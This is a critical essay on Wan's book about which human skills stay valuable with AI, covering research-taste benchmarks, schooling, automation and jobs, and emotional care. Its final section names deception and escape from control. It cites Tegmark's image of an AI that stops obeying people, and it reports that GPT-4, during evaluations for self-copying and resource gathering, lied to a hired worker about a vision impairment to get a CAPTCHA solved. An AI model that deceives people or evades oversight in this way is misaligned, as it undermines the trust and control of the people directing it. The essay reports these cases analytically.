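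In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can make that choice. They had a Claude model write proposals for research on AI safety and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would choose the higher-scored proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the models were close to the 50 per cent they would get by guessing.

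Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Strong general ability evidently didn't give them this kind of taste. But with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

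The human standard is also less solid than it looks from the 77 per cent figure, because the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before any discussion. Much of the taste in this benchmark emerged when people argued with one another, which Wan leaves out when he pictures one user choosing alone.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well AI generates research ideas. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that human scientists published in 2026. The proposals had similar tasks and methods to the papers but rarely the same concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models don't seem to have found good opportunities that people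 had missed.

Good presentation can fool human experts too. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from either people or AI. Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones once reviewers saw the finished projects, and the human ideas then scored higher on many measures. A person who chooses ideas by reading proposals may therefore keep the wrong ones.

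Other results give less support to the view that taste belongs to people. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks models to choose between two ways of continuing a long task. GPT-5.5 came second of 11 models on this test but eighth on a standard coding test, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came tenth on the taste test and fifth on the coding test. The ranking is rough because it covers so few models, but it suggests that taste is partly separate from technical skill and that some models already have more of it than others.

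AI can be trained to select good writing quite well. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu, in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), found that leading general models were barely better than chance at telling which of two texts was better written. They then trained a specialised model on professional writers' edits, and it chose correctly 74 per cent of the time. When it picked the best of several AI revisions, experienced writers preferred its choice 66 per cent of the time. Once enough experts have recorded their preferences, a person can hand over much of the selecting to AI.

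Wan's other argument for human taste doesn't depend on people choosing better than AI. A publisher once asked him for a preface, but he was busy and offered a short endorsement instead. When he read the book to write the endorsement, he realised that most readers would miss its point unless someone explained it, so he wrote the preface. He thought GPT couldn't do this yet. Even if it could, he expected readers to want another person's opinion, just as people look up reviews of a television series they have already watched. This reasoning applies to a preface or a personal letter, where it matters who wrote it, but it won't protect the job of someone who chooses stock photographs.

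## Curiosity, self-direction and the skills that stay valuable

Skill at choosing among AI's results is of little use to people who don't know what to ask for. Wan thinks exam-centred schools produce many such people. In *The Turning Point* he repeats a complaint by Qin Chunhua, head of Peking University's examination research institute, who had interviewed applicants in Shanghai. Qin found that their marks, artistic accomplishments and charity work were all alike, and that few could say what kind of person they hoped to become.

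### Schools that train children like machines

Wan compares these schools to supervised learning, a way of training AI in which people label examples as right or wrong and then test the result. He finds three faults in this kind of schooling. Pupils work for the approval of teachers, who judge them by marks and obedience. They become very sensitive to mistakes, because exams reward them for removing weaknesses. They also learn to ignore anything off the syllabus, because teachers tell them not to waste time on other books.

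Wan thinks creative people have the opposite traits. Scientists, artists and entrepreneurs seek approval from the public or from themselves, and sometimes define what counts as good. They give up what they do badly and care only whether their best work is good enough to win people over. They pursue novelty because it gives them an edge. Wan says talent, unlike AI, has to be indulged rather than disciplined.

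The comparison is a little unfair to AI. GPT learned mostly from unlabelled text on almost every subject, and Wan himself says that exam-trained students fall short even of GPT. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Since AI systems can already learn broadly and teach themselves, these abilities alone don't protect people from AI. Wan's case depends more on self-direction. He thinks machines are passive by nature, while people want to decide for themselves what to learn.

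Pablo Peña (2025), in an article for the International Monetary Fund, also argues that curiosity, critical thinking and self-management matter more with AI. He imagines training a language model on everything people had recorded by 1939, before John Lennon and Paul McCartney were born, and asking it for a song that fits critics' later descriptions of the Beatles. It would not write "Yesterday", because that song came from their lives. But nobody alive in 1939 could have written it either, and the model might have produced a different song that people loved as much. The example is a good reason to let children have experiences of their own, but it doesn't show that only humans can create.

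When a parent asked how to reconcile all this with the exam system, Wan recommended limited effort. If a child can score 80 or 90 with 70 per cent of their energy, and only 85 or 95 with all of it, he thinks the rest is better spent elsewhere. He added that the better off a family is, the less it matters which university the child attends. His advice is therefore safest for well-off families. He told another parent, whose child wanted to work in AI, that the child should aim for a good university, and that the most important preparation was mathematics, followed by wide reading. He would drop music and calligraphy lessons unless the child really enjoyed them.

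### Good moods and strong motives

Wan supports his case for freedom with psychology. Barbara Fredrickson's "broaden-and-build" theory holds that positive emotions widen people's attention, so they notice more and make new connections between ideas. Over time, these emotions also build confidence and friendships that help people cope with setbacks. Fear narrows attention and makes people overestimate the chance of misfortune.

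Wan argues that innovators need both a good mood and "motivational intensity", the urge to do something well when nobody has asked for it. His example of people who lack this urge is landlords with a dozen flats who spend their ample leisure fussing over bracelets and antiques. He also cites an experiment in which people watched videos of either kittens or desserts. The kitten viewers thought more broadly but had little urge to keep going, while the dessert viewers were more willing to dig into details. Wan concludes that innovators need to alternate between relaxed exploration and intense work.

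The experiment measured what people did just after watching a video, so it shows little about how to raise an inventor. Wan also cites research finding that innovators in rich countries come more often from wealthy families. He credits their leisure and sense of security, but wealthy parents can also provide better schools, introductions and second chances. The psychology gives him a reasonable case against keeping children in constant fear of exams, but much weaker support for his hope that tolerance will turn them into innovators.

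### Why Wan thinks people must choose the direction

Wan's more ambitious argument for self-direction comes from Stephen Wolfram, whom he calls the Kant of the AI age. *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) centers on computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to run them. We can predict that the sun will rise in the east next year, but no general formula gives the paths of three bodies pulling on one another in space, so astronomers have to calculate their movements step by step.

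Irreducible systems still contain what Wolfram calls "pockets" of regularity. In Wan's example, nobody can forecast next year's economy exactly, but economists can say that runaway inflation tends to make politics unstable. Because there are infinitely many such pockets, discoveries never run out. Wan builds the rest of his argument on this:

1. There will always be more to explore.
2. No AI can explore everything, so someone has to choose a direction.
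3. Mathematics doesn't say which direction is best, so the choice requires values.
4. Values come from biological and cultural history, which people have and AI lacks, so people must choose.

The first step is plausible, although it rests on a broad hypothesis of Wolfram's that Wan presents as settled mathematics. But an endless supply of work doesn't guarantee that people will be hired to do it. There will always be multiplications that nobody has done, yet no employer pays people to do them by hand. Wolfram admits that people may not care about the computations that remain. He expects surprises to keep creating needs, as connecting the world's computers created the need for computer security, but machines could meet those needs instead of people.

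The second step follows, since any AI has limited time and computing power. The third is true of final aims but not of every choice. A chess program can't examine every line of play either, but it chooses which to examine without values of its own, because its makers gave it the aim of winning. Wolfram words this part more carefully than Wan, writing that "something—or someone—will have to make a choice", and that if people are involved, they define what happens.

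The fourth step is the weakest, and Wan supplies much of the evidence against it. He agrees with Ilya Sutskever that a model trained to predict text learns about people's hopes, dreams and motives. Such a model has absorbed much of the history that, according to Wan, gives people their values. Its makers then train it to prefer some answers to others. It can rank research topics or charities by those preferences, whether or not it cares about any of them. People also get much of their history second-hand. The Song dynasty, for example, still shapes what Chinese readers admire.

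Wan argues that AI has no "silicon ancestors" and can only adopt human values. Yet adopted values can still guide a choice. Wan acknowledges that his argument assumes AI is not yet fully human. Wolfram thinks an AI would have to move around and be mortal, among other things, to take part in human history. He expects AIs to form their own history one day, with goals people might not recognise. Until then, people have a good claim to choose their own future because they will have to live in it, and this claim holds even if AI can choose.

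Wan also says that people living on a government income would still be useful, because they would steer society by choosing brands and tipping livestreamers. They would have some influence as customers, but they would depend on somebody else for the money.

### Does automation create more jobs than it destroys?

Wan is confident that new jobs will keep appearing. When automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, calls became cheaper, people made more of them and the industry employed more people. Computers did the same for accounting. Wan cites *The Power of Creative Destruction*, by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, for the general rule that automation lowers prices, which raises demand and leads firms to hire. He says the most automated industries added the most jobs, while firms that failed to automate shrank, outsourced or closed.

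The rule holds only if demand grows fast enough. If AI halves the labour in each unit of a service, employment stays level only when customers buy twice as much. Demand for telephone calls grew enough, but a household that files one tax return a year won't file two just because the price has fallen. Automated firms may also grow partly by taking customers from firms that are closing, in which case not all of their new jobs are a gain for the economy.

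AI may also do the extra work itself. Wan imagines homes showing a new picture every half hour and concludes that the world will need more people who are good at making AI art. Each home would show 48 pictures a day, and few households would pay a person to choose them. Wan acknowledges that image generators had already led some companies to lay off illustrators.

The historical argument is still popular. An opinion article in The National (2026) calls history "a useful antidote to technological pessimism", since every major technological revolution brought confident predictions that human labour was becoming obsolete. The 2026 ebook edition of Wolfram's essay likewise presents AI as changing which human activities people value, rather than ending work. But Wolfram also notes that new jobs often appear some time after the old ones disappear and require different skills.

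That gap becomes more serious if AI keeps improving quickly, because machines might learn a new occupation before people finish training for it. An automatic telephone exchange, by contrast, could not learn the jobs it helped create.

Wan expected rapid progress. In the book he reported that some insiders thought AGI would arrive around 2026. In early 2024 he also suggested that every household might be able to buy a robot within five years, or by about 2029.

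Citing the economist David Deming, Wan says that 5 per cent of American jobs required decision skills in 1960 and 30 per cent did in 2015, and that these jobs paid well. These figures are less encouraging than they look, because they end before ChatGPT and so can't show how AI affects such work. Decisions also include predictions, which Wan wants to hand over to machines, and the work that remains may need fewer people.

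### Six skills and a preference for generalists

Wan wants people to do the high-end work and leave the rest to AI. For that he recommends six skills:

- knowing which tool to use for a task;
- critical thinking, such as telling facts from opinions;
- structured, logical thinking, though not necessarily programming;
- art and philosophy, to improve judgment and help people understand others;
- leadership, at least of AI, which includes setting goals, planning steps and checking results;
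- explaining complicated ideas and persuading people to accept them.

He compares these skills to the liberal arts that aristocrats once studied, with AI as the servants. But he explains the first skill using ChatGPT's ability to choose which plug-in to call, so AI already had some of that skill when he wrote the list. AI agents that work through long tasks must also handle much of the planning. People keep a clearer advantage in deciding what the work is for and in winning the trust of those it affects.

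Wan also tells readers to be generalists. As a warning, he cites natural language processing, the field that tried to make computers understand human language. Its researchers spent decades working out rules and methods, and then GPT learned to do most of the field's work without them. Wan would steer his own son towards data science, which has more uses. He makes an exception for true experts and fast learners. He thinks AI helps humanities graduates most, because they can now analyse data by asking in ordinary language.

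A ShanghaiTech University report on modernising Chinese education (2026) gives this advice mixed support. It finds that degree subjects requiring high marks are the most exposed to AI because their work follows rules, which fits Wan's complaint about exams. But it also finds that craft workers, many of whom are specialists, are better placed because they combine manual skill with emotional value for customers.

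A harder problem is how people will learn to do high-end work. Zhang (2026), in *AI Won't Replace Humans*, describes a student who had written a polished paper with AI. When he asked why she had framed part of the argument that way, she said, "AI suggested it." Zhang points out that young lawyers used to develop their instincts by reviewing contracts, and young reporters by rewriting press releases. If AI takes over this work, firms will want experience that beginners cannot get.

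This is an opinion article, not a study of employment, but Wan's account of intuition supports its argument. Wan describes an experienced police officer who can spot likely thieves at a glance in a railway station because he has seen so many. By that account, judgment comes partly from repetition. Wan is probably right that students can leave long calculations to computers, but he doesn't say how they would get the officer's years of practice if machines did all the routine work.

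### Feelings, bodies and love

Wan's account of the strengths humans still have comes from *The Threshold* (2023), a book on leadership by Nick Chatrath, a former chief executive. Chatrath expects people to keep an advantage over AI for some time in bodily awareness, in understanding themselves and others, and in thinking about questions such as what life is for. He recommends quiet reflection, attention to the body, independent thinking and a growing awareness of other people and the wider world.

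He gives four reasons why AI will struggle with emotion. People hide their feelings and show them differently in different cultures. They learn about other people's feelings through years of contact, including quarrels. Emotions depend on so much context that computing them may be impractical. And a blind person cannot learn from a description what it is like to see red.

The first three reasons concern recognising emotions and responding to them, and other parts of Wan's book cast doubt on them. In 2017 OpenAI trained a model only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, yet it could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than any other system of the time. It did this without a body or a childhood, although reviews are much easier to read than a family argument.

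People may also feel understood by a program, and trust it, even though it understands and feels nothing. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that played a therapist by picking out keywords and giving stock replies. His colleagues confided in it, and a secretary asked to be left alone with it.

Chatrath's strongest example is an old person in a nursing home where all the nurses are robots. He thinks the resident would feel abandoned however attentive the robots were, and that a little careless affection from one human nurse would mean far more. Wan agrees, and notes that people still prefer to watch human chess champions although machines play better. But he also reports that many old people in Japan treat their care robots as their own children.

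Wan also argues from history that people love most deeply what they can't replace. Rich men in imperial China had beautiful concubines and obedient servants, but the poet Su Dongpo mourned his wife for years and gave concubines away. However, someone who has confided in the same AI companion for ten years might consider it irreplaceable too.

His two main authorities disagree about what this means for work. Chatrath expects human love to become the scarcest and most valued thing in a world of superintelligent AI. Wolfram suspects that people think only a human can provide care or encouragement because humans do those jobs now. Zhang is closer to Chatrath, and writes fondly of a bookshop owner who remembers customers by what they read. But he admits that the shop probably makes little economic sense and that he sometimes leaves without buying anything, which shows that people can value human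 company highly without paying enough for anyone to live on it.

### If AI acquires these strengths

Wan says there is no sufficient reason to believe that advanced AI can never be humble, settle conflicts, play or love. He thinks people should develop these qualities anyway, because someone who is less capable than AI and also arrogant, quarrelsome and unloving will have nothing to offer. He argues that if AI does all the servants' work, people will have to become gentlemen, and if AI learns that as well, they will have to become sages. The alternative he suggests is becoming pets. This is a good reason to become a better person, but it no longer explains why employers would need such people.

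His other, more serious reservation is that all his advice assumes AI has no goals of its own. He takes this concern from the physicist Max Tegmark, who imagines an AI that reprograms itself, finds its own energy and stops obeying people. Wan says his plans would then be meaningless, and he asks why AI could not unexpectedly develop a will of its own, as it did with reasoning.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside evaluators tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources, and found early versions ineffective at this. But during the tests, the model asked a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. The evaluators had given it the task, so the lie doesn't show that it had its own goals. But an AI with its own goals could lie in the same way to the people who were supposed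 to direct it.
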